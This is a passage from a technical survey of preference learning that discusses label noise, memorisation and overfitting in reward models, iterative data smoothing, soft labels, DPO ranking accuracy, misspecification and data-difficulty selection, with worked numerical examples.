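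Flipping labels changed confidence more than accuracy. If annotators prefer a response 90% of the time and 30% of the labels are then flipped, the response wins only 66% of the time in the altered data. The reward margin that best fits the labels shrinks from 2.2 to 0.66, but its sign stays the same, and accuracy depends only on the sign. For a model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench, the average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency fell from 0.183 to 0.086, so the flips made an overconfident model better calibrated. Better calibration doesn't necessarily mean a better model, because, as Shen and colleagues point out, a model that always predicted the average label would have no calibration error.

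Predictions moved towards 0.5 faster for models trained on HH-RLHF and on LMSYS, a set of votes comparing chatbots, than for models trained on the other datasets. Shen and colleagues suggest that the HH-RLHF labels were noisier to start with. If 25% of them were already wrong, flipping 30% of all the labels at random would leave 40% wrong, and the remaining margins would be so small that sampling error could easily reverse them.

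This robustness doesn't hold everywhere. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on Skywork-Reward, a carefully filtered dataset, and tested it on RewardBench. Its accuracy fell from 83.85% to 69.41% when they flipped 20% of the labels and to 60.60% when they flipped 40%.

*Secrets of RLHF*, also from 2024, looked for wrong labels that were already in the data. Its researchers trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the pairs in a different order, and averaged the ten reward margins for every pair. About 25% of the training pairs had a negative average, meaning the models on average preferred the rejected response. The researchers then sorted the pairs by average margin, divided them into tenths and trained a separate reward model on each tenth.

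Models trained on the lowest two tenths of pairs did worse than guessing on the validation set, but models trained on the same pairs with flipped labels were useful. The next two tenths, with margins around zero, gave models that were correct about half the time. All higher tenths gave good models, though the highest tenth did not give the best one.

A strongly negative margin is different from a weak one, although the lowest 20% are sometimes called the weakest preferences. In one example, about how to study for a test, the average margin was −5.86, so the models clearly preferred the rejected response. Models trained on random labels would guess. To do worse than that, a model must have learned a rule that contradicts most of the other labels.

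The result is partly due to how the researchers chose these pairs. They picked the pairs whose labels contradicted the pattern in the whole dataset, and a model trained only on such pairs will learn the opposite pattern. This would happen even if every label were sampled from the Bradley-Terry model, so evidence that many of the labels are wrong has to come from another judge. In the validation set, GPT-4 agreed with the labels of only 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest margins, compared with 54.4% of pairs with margins near zero and 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins. GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' biases, so this is only partial confirmation.

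The validation scores also suggest that some label errors in HH-RLHF are predictable. Reward models trained on the uncorrected labels scored higher on the original validation labels than models trained with flipped or softened labels. On validation labels from GPT-4, the models trained with corrections were more stable and did better overall. Since none of the models saw the validation pairs in training, those trained on uncorrected labels must have learned patterns that the original annotators followed in both sets and that GPT-4 did not.

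### Random error and stable disagreement

A label that goes against the majority may be a slip, or it may be the honest choice of someone with different preferences. Liu and colleagues include both in one model of an annotator. With probability $\eta$ the annotator takes care, and the label is a draw from the preferences of the population. Otherwise the annotator flips a coin. If a share $m$ of the population prefers the more popular response, the best possible accuracy on that pair is

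$$\eta m + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\eta)$$

For example, if 90% of people prefer one response and annotators take care 80% of the time, the ceiling on accuracy is 82%. Perfectly careful annotators would raise it only to 90%, because the other 10% of people prefer the other response. Liu and colleagues argue that such pairs have no single true label.

Stable disagreement between annotators lowers the ceiling on accuracy only when the model's input doesn't show whose preference it is predicting. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer a one-sentence answer about rice and 40% always prefer a list. A model given only the prompt and the two responses can reach 60% accuracy. If it is also given the annotator's group, it can reach 100%. But if everyone prefers the one-sentence answer and 40% of the labels are mistakes, the ceiling is 60% with or without that information.

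A majority vote from a large panel hides whether people disagreed because of random slips or because they form two groups with stable, different preferences. Either way, the one-sentence answer wins every time, which raises the accuracy ceiling towards 100%. The vote recovers what everyone prefers if the disagreement came from random slips, but if there are two stable groups, the majority label is wrong for 40% of the people, even though it is easy to predict.

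The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't distinguish the two causes either. When two responses differ in reward by 1, it predicts that 26.9% of labels will favor the one with the lower reward. Sun and colleagues derive the formula from annotators who are perfectly consistent but have personal biases, so all of those labels could come from disagreement.

Asking the same person to label a pair twice can separate carelessness from real differences in preference. A careless annotator will often give a different answer the second time, while one with an unusual but stable preference will repeat the first. Annotators with stable preferences who take care 80% of the time and guess at random otherwise would repeat their own label on 82% of pairs, however much they disagreed with one another. Liu and colleagues recommend monitoring annotators by self-consistency because comparing them with an expert doesn't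 work well when preferences legitimately differ.

Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the causes without repeated labels by looking for cycles, in which most designers prefer image A to B, B to C, and C to A. They expected more cycles than chance if the designers belonged to factions with different tastes, and fewer if the designers shared a weak common ranking and added personal noise. Random rankings would produce a cycle for 21.1% of prompts. The observed rates ranged from 6.2% to 15.0% and were significantly below chance on four of the nine criteria. They concluded that there were no factions.

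The test can't support that conclusion for two factions. If three designers rank the images A, B, C, D and two rank them in reverse, the majority always follows the first ranking, so no cycle occurs. The dataset also contains signs of stable individual differences. In one panel, the pair of designers who disagreed most included the same person on all five criteria. In the other panel, one designer was in that pair on three of four criteria. This could reflect a distinct taste or less careful work, and repeated labels would show which.

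The emotion study estimated how much of the apparent limit on accuracy came from careless labels. It modelled each annotator as reporting a real judgement most of the time and a random label otherwise. With seven emotion classes, removing the effect of the random labels cut the study's lowest estimate of the unavoidable error from 25.8% to 19.7%. The method requires texts labelled by several annotators, with a record of who gave each label.

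How much a reward model could still improve on HH-RLHF depends on why annotators disagree. If the disagreement comes from labeling mistakes, the ceiling is about 75%, so a model that scores 72% can gain only about 3 points. If it comes from stable differences between annotators, a model that also received information about the annotator could score well above 75%.

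## How reward models memorise preference pairs

Label noise limits a model's accuracy on new pairs, but the model can learn a training pair's label even when it is wrong. The Bradley-Terry loss encourages this because, on a pair with a single label, the loss keeps falling as the reward margin in favour of the labelled response grows.

### Why the margin keeps growing

Suppose annotators compare the same two responses $n$ times and prefer the first one $k$ times. If the model gives the first response a margin of $m$, the total loss on these labels is

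$$-k \ln \sigma(m) - (n-k)\ln \sigma(-m)$$

If $k$ of $n$ votes prefer one response, the loss on that pair is lowest when the reward margin is $m = \ln\frac{k}{n-k}$, which is 0.85 for seven votes out of ten. If all the votes agree, the best margin is infinite. This includes every pair with only one label, as most preference pairs have.

The margin $m$ grows slowly because the gradient of the loss with respect to $m$ has size $1/(1+e^m)$, which shrinks as $m$ grows. Under gradient descent with small steps, $m$ grows roughly as the logarithm of training time, and going from 5 to 10 takes more than 140 times as long as going from 0 to 5. Training that stops early therefore leaves most margins moderate.

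Training a reward model can't change the margin on one pair without affecting others, because all pairs share the model's weights. But once the model ranks every training pair as labelled, training can lower the loss further without changing any ranking. For example, doubling the linear head $u$ doubles every margin, including those on pairs with wrong labels.

Implicit rewards can also diverge, but only downwards. In the earlier example about cooked rice, the reference model gave the chosen response a log-probability of −48, and $\beta$ was 0.1. A probability can't exceed 1, so that response's implicit reward can't exceed 4.8. Once it reaches that limit, the margin can grow only if the rejected response becomes less probable.

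### Three options, one of them compared once

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows the effect in an example without a language model. Three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so option 1 beats each of the others 73% of the time. The dataset compares options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once.

A thousand comparisons give an estimate of option 1's lead over option 2 with a standard error of about 0.07. Option 3 is compared only once, with option 1. Option 1 wins that comparison with probability 0.73, and its fitted lead over option 3 then goes to infinity. If option 3 wins instead, which happens with probability 0.27, its fitted reward goes to infinity. A system that picks the option with the highest fitted reward will then always pick option 3 and get a true reward of 0 instead of 1.

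Ranking options 1 and 3 the wrong way round would lower held-out accuracy by only about 0.05 percentage points if new comparisons come in the same proportions, because only one in 1,001 would be between those two options. But the expected loss on new comparisons has no upper limit, even if the better option won the single training comparison, because the model gives option 3 no chance of winning and it still wins 27% of the time.

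Their Theorem 2.2 generalises the example. For any sample size $n$ above 500, there is a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the expected loss of the fitted rewards exceeds that of the true rewards by an arbitrarily large amount. The proof keeps the same true rewards and sets the probability of drawing the pair of options 1 and 3 to $1/n$. That pair then occurs exactly once in at least 36% of samples, and option 3 wins in at least 26% of those cases, which gives just over 0.09. This bound is conservative for the loss, because a single win for option 1 also makes the loss diverge, so the true probability is at least 0.36. The 0.09 bound better fits the other consequence, that the system picks the wrong option.

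The theorem assumes that training fully minimises the loss, that rewards have no upper or lower limit, and that each option's reward can be adjusted independently. It also allows the rare comparison to become rarer as the sample grows. If the comparison frequencies stay fixed, the fitted rewards converge to the true ones as the sample grows.

As in the bad case, most responses in preference datasets appear in only one comparison, but a reward model computes their scores from shared features instead of fitting each score separately. The theorem shows how much harm a memorised comparison can do to the loss, but not how often this happens in language models. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao call the loss's weakness on rarely compared options the root cause of overfitting, but say in their conclusion that bias in the preference data may also contribute.

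They also use the example to explain why short training works. If all rewards start equal and the model takes one gradient step on the whole dataset, each option's reward is proportional to its wins minus its losses. Suppose option 1 has won 731 of 1,000 comparisons against option 2 and lost its only comparison with option 3. Its net score is 461, while option 3's is 1. After one step, option 1 is far ahead, and option 3 overtakes it only after much longer training. This single step is a loose analogy for one epoch of language model training, which usually contains thousands of steps. In this example, early stopping would also keep a good option's reward low if it had few comparisons.

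### Iterative data smoothing

Their remedy, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels along with the model. Each label $y$ starts at 1 for the response that the annotator preferred. In every epoch, the model first trains on the current labels. Each label then moves part of the way towards the model's new prediction:

$$y_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,y_t + \beta\,\sigma\big(r_{t+1}(a) - r_{t+1}(a')\big)$$

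Here $a$ is the preferred response and $a'$ the other one. The constant $\beta$, which is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO, sets how fast the labels move and was 0.7 in the language model experiments. If the model gives a label a probability of 0.6 after the first epoch, the label drops from 1 to 0.72, which lowers the best margin from infinity to 0.94. If the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the label drops to 0.44, and the next epoch trains the model weakly towards the opposite ranking.

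The method should protect rare comparisons because margins and labels change at different speeds. When a pair has many comparisons, its margin approaches the observed odds before its labels have moved far. When it has few, its labels move towards 0.5 before the margin has grown much, so the two rewards stay close together.

This method also needs early stopping, because if it runs for long enough, all rewards become equal and all labels become 0.5. The proof that frequent comparisons get the right margins covers only runs in which the labels move very little in total. With $\beta = 0.7$, the labels move most of the way to the model's predictions in a single epoch, so the proof doesn't apply to the language model experiments. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao also tried a version that keeps the labels fixed and weights each pair by the model's confidence. With unlimited data it can settle at the true rewards,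 but in preliminary experiments it overfitted and did worse than the version that updates the labels.

The main experiment used prompts and responses from HH-RLHF. A reward model with six billion parameters supplied the true rewards, and the labels were drawn at random using the Bradley-Terry formula. Reward models with 125 million, one billion and three billion parameters were then trained on these labels. With the standard loss, they began to overfit after one or two epochs, but with smoothing, their test loss kept falling. Some of that fall may have occurred because the procedure also went back, at the end of each epoch, to the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

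With the standard loss, random draws from a fixed rule were enough to cause overfitting. The labels were synthetic, so annotators' carelessness or unusual tastes could not have contributed.

### Evidence on one epoch against several

Many developers train reward models for a single epoch. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao cite Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, who noted in 2022 that test loss can rise after the first epoch. The handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still gives the rule as "1 epoch only!" It also warns that validation accuracy above 75% often means overfitting to annotation artefacts. This is different from memorising training pairs, which doesn't help a model rank unrelated new ones.

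*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* tracks a reward model with seven billion parameters over several epochs on HH-RLHF. Training and validation performance rose almost together in the first epoch. After that, training performance kept improving, while validation performance stopped rising and fell slightly. In another run, validation performance peaked at around 4,500 steps, near the end of the first epoch, which takes about 4,800 steps with about 153,000 training pairs and batches of 32.

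The model may have memorised some training pairs during the first epoch, even though its training and held-out accuracy matched closely. Training curves usually record accuracy on each batch before the model updates on it. Every batch in the first epoch is new to the model, so the curve effectively measures held-out accuracy. To see a generalisation gap after one epoch, a developer has to score the training pairs again.

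Cohere's report on *Command A* gives the strongest warning, attributing a "catastrophic collapse in performance" on a second epoch to memorisation. Its section on reward models gives no figures for the collapse and doesn't name the measure of performance, so the result is hard to compare with others.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a study of response length, found no such collapse. The researchers trained reward models based on Llama-7B for five epochs to study how their margins changed, and reported that evaluation accuracy hadn't fallen significantly even by then. The checkpoints used elsewhere in the paper, trained for only one or two epochs, scored 61.5% on WebGPT (questions with long answers), 70% on Stack (technical questions) and 80% on RLCD (conversations with synthetic labels).

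A small drop in accuracy would have been easy to miss on WebGPT. Its evaluation set has about 1,600 pairs, so the standard error of an accuracy near 61.5% is about 1.2 points. In 2026, Verhoeven and colleagues measured declines of only two or three points between the first and third epochs. Malik and colleagues found in 2025 that training for more than one epoch can help, but they tested this on a benchmark of mostly unseen prompts rather than on held-out pairs from the training source.

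These reports may disagree partly because the models memorised different amounts. Singhal and colleagues found that most training pairs had average margins near zero over epochs two to five, so their models had fitted most of the data only weakly and memorised little that could do harm. The researchers also appear to have used LoRA, which can limit memorisation because it freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. The learning rate alone doesn't explain the difference, since it was $10^{-5}$ both in their study and in the HH-RLHF experiment of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, where overfitting began after one or two epochs.

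The number of epochs that is safe may also depend on the dataset. When Zhu, Jordan and Jiao repeated their experiment on TLDR, a set of summary comparisons, test accuracy didn't drop significantly, although it had on HH-RLHF.

Epoch curves give only averages, so they can't show which pairs a model memorised. Verhoeven and colleagues measured memorisation for individual pairs. They trained many models on different subsets of the data, then compared how often models that had trained on a pair classified it correctly with how often models that hadn't did. The difference between the two rates is the pair's counterfactual memorisation. A pair with rates of 0.95 when trained on and 0.30 when held out has a counterfactual memorisation of 0.65. A pair that follows a general rule might have rates of 0.98 and 0.95, a difference of only 0.03.

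The generalisation gap is the average of these differences over all pairs, so the measure shows which pairs the gap comes from. In their data, most pairs scored high even when held out, and strongly memorised pairs were rare. The measures were strongly correlated across models of different sizes, which suggests that larger and smaller models tend to memorise the same pairs.

### Rising loss at constant accuracy

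Some of the reported results also differ because they use different metrics. The 2022 warning was about test loss, while Singhal and colleagues reported accuracy. Loss can rise while accuracy stays the same, as with the overconfident model in the discussion of label noise.

The table shows a hypothetical model that correctly ranks all its training pairs and 70% of its held-out pairs. All margins have the same size, and only that size changes during training.

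| Size of every margin | Training loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 3.00 |

At a margin of 2, the held-out loss is already worse than the 0.69 from guessing, though the model still ranks 70% of new pairs correctly. Real reward models can become this confident. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, most predicted probabilities ended up close to 0 or 1 on both training and validation pairs. The standard model took about 10,000 steps, or roughly two epochs, to reach this point.

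A developer can check how much of the rise in loss comes from the scale of the rewards alone by dividing them all by a constant chosen on held-out pairs. In the table, dividing the last row's rewards by about 12 brings the held-out loss back to 0.61 without changing any ranking. If the loss is still higher than that of an earlier checkpoint rescaled in the same way, scale doesn't explain the whole rise.

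This overconfidence doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, but in reinforcement learning it weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Reward models with similar accuracy can also produce different tuned models. In the TLDR experiment, standard training and smoothing produced reward models with similar loss and accuracy, but the language models tuned against them differed significantly in true reward.

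Raw scores can rise without the model's predictions becoming more confident. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* reports that rewards jumped at the ends of epochs while the difference between chosen and rejected responses hardly changed. Bradley-Terry predictions depend only on that difference, so a rise shared by both responses doesn't affect them.

### Strong preferences and soft labels

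Margins can also grow quickly when the training pairs are easy. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trained a reward model on only the 10% of HH-RLHF pairs with the strongest preferences. The model fitted surface patterns, and its training loss fell almost to zero while its validation loss rose.

Soft labels prevented this. Instead of treating the chosen response as certain to win, the loss gives the opposite outcome a small weight $\alpha$:

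$$-(1-\alpha)\ln\sigma(m) - \alpha\ln\sigma(-m)$$

The best margin is now $\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ it is 2.2, and the loss can't fall below 0.33. That training loss stayed above zero therefore doesn't show which features the model learned. Validation performance improved significantly, which is better evidence. An adaptive margin, which trains the model to separate responses more widely when the preference is stronger, helped only a little by itself but worked well with soft labels.

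Soft labels made almost no difference on pairs with weak preferences, probably because the model's margins on such pairs seldom grow large enough for the limit to matter. Ordinary label smoothing uses the same $\alpha$ for every pair it is applied to, whereas in iterative data smoothing each pair's label depends on the model's prediction.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports a similar pattern for DPO. The researchers sampled several responses per prompt from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one for training. Taking more samples widens the gap between the two scores. If scores are normally distributed, the expected gap is about 2.3 standard deviations with five samples and almost 6 with 400.

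The training loss fell as the number of samples per prompt rose, but the tuned model didn't keep improving. Its length-corrected win rate on the Alpaca evaluation was 45.2% with 5 samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. With 400 samples, replacing the worst response with one about two standard deviations below the average raised the win rate to 49.1%. A lower training loss can therefore come from easier pairs and need not mean a better model, although win rates measure the quality of generated text and don't show how well the implicit reward would rank held-out pairs.

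## Pairs that a model fails to learn even in training

If a model never learns to rank a certain kind of pair, those pairs hardly affect the generalisation gap, because they lower both training and held-out accuracy. In 2024, Chen and colleagues reported what seem to be widespread failures of this kind. Most of the openly available tuned models they tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. But these accuracies are low largely because the measure doesn't subtract the reference model's probabilities.

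These scores are weak evidence about training, because many of the models had probably never trained on these datasets. For instance, Tulu-2-7B had a length-normalised ranking accuracy of 54.6% on training pairs from HH-RLHF before DPO and 54.0% after it, but nothing indicates that its DPO data included those pairs. The UltraFeedback scores are also on a different scale, because a model had to put four responses in exactly the right order, which guessing achieves 4.2% of the time (one in 24). Zephyr 7B DPO did so in 3.5% of cases with length normalisation.

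### The ranking accuracy of a perfect optimum

Chen and colleagues also calculated how well a model would rank pairs if it minimised the DPO loss perfectly. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers the chosen response. As with repeated votes on one pair, the expected loss is lowest at an implicit reward margin of $\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. That margin is also $\beta$ times the change that tuning makes to the log-odds between the two responses. Equating the two gives their Theorem 3.1, here in logarithms:

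$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi^*(y^- \mid x)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that $\alpha$ is the true share and not an estimate from a few votes, and that the trained model is flexible enough to reach the optimum. The same formula holds for reinforcement learning with a perfect reward model. The idealised ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which the left-hand side is positive.

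Chen and colleagues estimated it on a validation set from AlpacaFarm in which four people had judged each pair. They didn't know $\beta$ for every model, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10 and reported the median result. The models' actual ranking accuracies were 19 to 59 percentage points lower than these estimates. The gap was smallest for Gemma 7B IT with length normalisation (54% actual, 73% estimated) and largest for Llama 2 7B Chat without it (40% actual, 99% estimated).

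The idealised figures without length normalisation look too high for the larger values of $\beta$. At $\beta = 10$, even a unanimous vote shifts the log-odds by only about 0.7 nats, after the small correction that Chen and colleagues add to avoid infinite odds. The untuned models rank only about 40% of these pairs correctly, so for the optimum to reach 91%, the lowest value reported for Llama 2 7B Chat, they would have to misrank about half of all pairs by less than 0.7 nats. The log-probabilities of whole responses usually differ by much more, especially when one response is longer. A large gap is more plausible at $\beta = 0.01$, where a three-to-one vote shifts the log-odds by 110 nats.

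The length-normalised figures have a different problem. The theorem determines the difference between two total log-probabilities, so putting per-token averages into its formula doesn't give the length-normalised ranking of the DPO optimum.

Even a correct estimate of the gap wouldn't show how much of it comes from failures in training. The idealised model has fitted the votes on the validation pairs, while a real model has to predict them from other data. Some of those votes are also noise. If 75% of people prefer one response, four raters will all choose it in 32% of cases, and the calculation then treats the preference as almost certain.

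### Why DPO rarely reverses a wrong ranking

Chen and colleagues got more direct evidence by training GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF and tracking 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference model's wrong rankings by the time validation loss was lowest. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. Yet the training loss fell throughout, and the reward margins grew on most pairs.

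Their Theorem 4.1 explains how this can happen. Let $c$ be the log-odds by which the reference model favours the rejected response. The tuned model ranks the pair correctly if and only if

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x, y^+, y^-) \le -\ln\sigma(\beta c)$$

The required loss falls roughly exponentially as $\beta c$ grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is 0.20 for a reference error of 15 nats and 0.00005 for an error of 100 nats.

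Suppose 75% of raters prefer a full answer about storing rice to a very short one, and the reference model favours the short answer by 15 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, the log-odds at the optimum are

$$-15 + \frac{1}{0.1}\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = -15 + 10.99 = -4.01$$

Perfect training has reduced the odds in favour of the short answer from about 3.3 million:1 to about 55:1, but the ranking is still wrong by 4 nats. The implicit reward margin is $0.1 \times (-4.01 + 15) = 1.10$, which gives a predicted probability of 75%. The implicit reward therefore matches the raters' preferences exactly, even though the pair counts as an error in ranking accuracy.

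Correcting the ranking would require a margin of at least 1.5, which corresponds to a predicted probability of at least 82%. This would overstate the raters' preference and raise the expected loss from 0.562 to at least 0.576 nats. With $\beta = 0.05$, the optimum has the same implicit reward margin of 1.10, but it ranks the pair correctly, giving the preferred response a log-probability 7 nats higher than the other's.

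At a perfect optimum, the implicit reward ranks every pair as most raters do, however badly the reference model ranked it. A model can therefore have a ranking accuracy of 40% and a reward accuracy of 100% against majority preferences, so the low ranking accuracy doesn't by itself show underfitting. The late improvement in ranking accuracy also fits this account, because HH-RLHF has one label per pair, and a model that trains for long enough can memorise that label and reverse even a strong preference of the reference model.

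The implicit reward also ranks some pairs wrongly. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user looking for a VPN service says that he will check its reviews. The chosen response is a long paragraph of advice, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The reference model gives the short reply a log-probability 458 nats higher. At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, the loss on this pair averaged 3.05 over three runs. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, and anything higher means that the pair is ranked wrongly. The implicit reward must therefore have ranked it wrongly in at least one run.

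The short reply suits the conversation, and another annotator might well have preferred it, so this failure doesn't necessarily mean that the model was too small. Chen and colleagues observe that their hard pairs are much longer than the easy ones, and that the easy pairs generally have a chosen response that is clearly better. Length and doubtful labels could both contribute to the difficulty, but a few examples aren't enough to separate their effects.

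Higher ranking accuracy doesn't reliably mean better text either. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose along with the model's win rate, the share of its answers that a GPT-4 judge preferred to a baseline's. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving.

### When no model in the class can express the true reward

The argument so far assumes a model flexible enough to match the raters' preferences on every pair. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyses what happens without that assumption. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. For DPO, this means that no setting of the language model's parameters gives an implicit reward equal to the true one, up to a constant for each prompt.

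Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO then finds the closest implicit reward it can express, where closeness depends on which responses the dataset compares. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of implicit rewards that the model can express and $n_{x,y,y'}$ the number of comparisons between responses $y$ and $y'$ to prompt $x$. With unlimited data, DPO's solution is

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{r^*}(y \succ y' \mid x) \,\|\, P_r(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)$$

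The divergence $d_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the predicted probability of a preference is from the true one. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward $r^*$, every term can be zero and the counts don't affect the solution, as long as the data compare enough of the responses. If $\mathcal{R}$ doesn't contain $r^*$, the model has to accept larger errors on some pairs to reduce errors on others, and the solution favors the pairs that are compared more often. The set $\mathcal{R}$ is the only part of the proof specific to DPO, so the same trade-off applies to an explicit reward model within its own set of functions.

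Their example has three responses, here called A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely. Raising the implicit reward of A relative to C lowers that of B relative to C by the same amount, so no value of $\theta$ puts both A and B above C.

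If most of the data compare A with C, DPO fits that comparison better and the others worse. The table also shows the fit when the data contain equal numbers of each comparison.

| Comparison | True margin | Fitted margin, mostly A against C | Fitted margin, equal counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 1 | −2 | 0.85 |
| A over C | 1 | 1 | −0.43 |
| B over C | 2 | −1 | 0.43 |

In the unbalanced case, the policy makes the best response less likely than before training, and the average true reward falls. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model would not lower the average true reward, because the policy could always stay unchanged. The example assumes unlimited data from the Bradley-Terry model and exact minimisation of the loss, so neither noisy labels in the usual sense nor a bad optimiser causes the failure. Gopalan and colleagues' general analysis assumes a large $\beta$, which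 keeps the tuned model close to the reference, but in this example the reversal occurs at any $\beta$ because the implicit reward margins are exactly proportional to $\theta$.

A standard held-out set might not reveal the problem if nearly all of its pairs also compare A with C. The model then scores close to the label ceiling of 73% on both training and held-out data while getting the other two comparisons wrong. A test set with equal numbers of each comparison would expose the error. The model trained on equal numbers of each comparison underfits visibly, because it ranks A against C wrongly however much data it receives.

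A large language model is far less constrained than a policy with one parameter. It can't express every possible reward over all texts, but as Gopalan and colleagues point out, it usually has many more parameters than there are training pairs, so it can fit most of the labels it sees if training continues long enough. Misspecification therefore explains errors that persist as data is added better than it explains a failure to fit a particular training set.

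Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each training response. A penalty restricts the offsets to directions that would not change the solution of reinforcement learning near the reference model. The offsets can then account for preferences that the language model's implicit reward can't express, so training no longer has to distort the model to fit them.

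When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench 2, DPO improved accuracy by 14% over the untuned model and AuxDPO by 32%. When the training and test pairs both came from RewardBench 2, the improvements were 56% and 67%. AuxDPO also did significantly better than DPO on smaller models when only the last layer or a small adapter was trainable, as one would expect if a restricted model class were part of the problem.

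These results don't establish misspecification as the cause. The test measured ranking accuracy, not how well the implicit reward fitted the pairs. Each training response has its own offset, so the offsets might also help by absorbing wrong labels.

### Learning order and model capacity

One model may learn to rank a pair correctly when another cannot. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, define a pair's learned step as the training step after which its implicit reward margin stays above 0.4. They measured it for 300 pairs from UltraFeedback in 40 runs, training each of four models, with two to nine billion parameters, on ten subsets of the training data. The models learned to rank the pairs in much the same order across runs.

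The 300 pairs were held out, so their order reflects how soon learning from other pairs carried over to them. Gao and colleagues used held-out pairs because the order of training pairs would partly depend on when the model saw them. The result shows consistent difficulty in generalisation, but not which pairs a model would fail to fit if it trained on them.

Consistency doesn't show why a pair is difficult either. A mislabeled pair contradicts what a model learns from other pairs in every run, so the model will always learn it late or never. Nearly evenly split opinions have a similar effect. A margin of 0.4 corresponds to a predicted probability of 60%, so if only 55% of people prefer the chosen response, a perfectly calibrated model will never count as having learned the pair.

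Checking every pair after every training step takes a lot of compute, so Gao and colleagues used validation loss, which takes less. They split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and computed its loss on the other. Three splits gave six models and three loss values per pair. The rank correlation between average validation loss and average learned step was between 0.92 and 0.94 for each of the four language models.

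They then tested whether training on the difficult pairs helped four language models of seven to nine billion parameters. To measure win rates, a reward model compared the tuned models' answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate on UltraFeedback by 9.4% overall. Training on only the easiest half of UltraFeedback worked about as well in random order as in order of difficulty, so most of the benefit came from leaving out difficult pairs.

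Their method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of the pairs in order of difficulty. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, it raised a Mistral 7B model's win rate from 12.5% with ordinary DPO to 28.9%, and a Llama 3 8B model's from 15.5% to 25.3%. Gao and colleagues also report that the implicit reward became more accurate on test pairs. They acknowledge that the method tends to favour longer responses. The difficulty measure may contribute to this, because an implicit reward sums over tokens, so long responses can reach large margins more easily.

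To test for wrong labels, they flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset, and performance still declined. They concluded that label noise wasn't the main cause. But flipping every label in a group helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If 30% were wrong, flipping would make 70% wrong. Flipping also wouldn't help with pairs on which opinion is evenly split.

A more selective test gives stronger evidence for their conclusion. When they flipped only the labels that a strong reward model identified as wrong, the win rate of ordinary DPO on Mistral 7B rose only from 12.5% to 13.1%. Label noise may still play some part, because the difficult pairs did more harm in UltraFeedback, which is known to contain wrong labels, than in the cleaner dataset.

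The best evidence for a limit on capacity comes from Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes. As Gao and colleagues added pairs in order of difficulty, the win rate peaked at 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model and at 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. If wrong labels were the only problem, the best share should be similar for every size, unless wrong labels harm larger models less. The exact positions of the peaks are uncertain because they come from parabolas fitted to the win rates of ten runs per size.

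A pair's difficulty also depended somewhat on the model used to measure it. A seven-billion-parameter model did slightly worse when trained on pairs ordered by their difficulty for a three-billion-parameter model than when trained on pairs ordered by their difficulty for itself.

### Whether to discard difficult pairs

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that difficult pairs are useful if a model trains on them differently. They consider a pair harder when its two responses got closer ratings from a language model as the dataset was built. This measure doesn't depend on the model in training. The answer that recommends leaving rice on the counter might get a much lower rating than the safe one, so the pair would count as easy even for a small model that can't tell which answer is better.

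One study trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs with large, medium and small rating differences. On pairs with smaller differences, the training loss fell more slowly, reward accuracy was lower and reward margins stayed smaller. Because these figures come from training, they show more directly than Gao and colleagues' held-out measure that an implicit reward fits some pairs less well. But pairs with nearly equal ratings are also more likely to be ranked in the wrong order, and many may have no clear winner, so the result doesn't show that the model lacked capacity.

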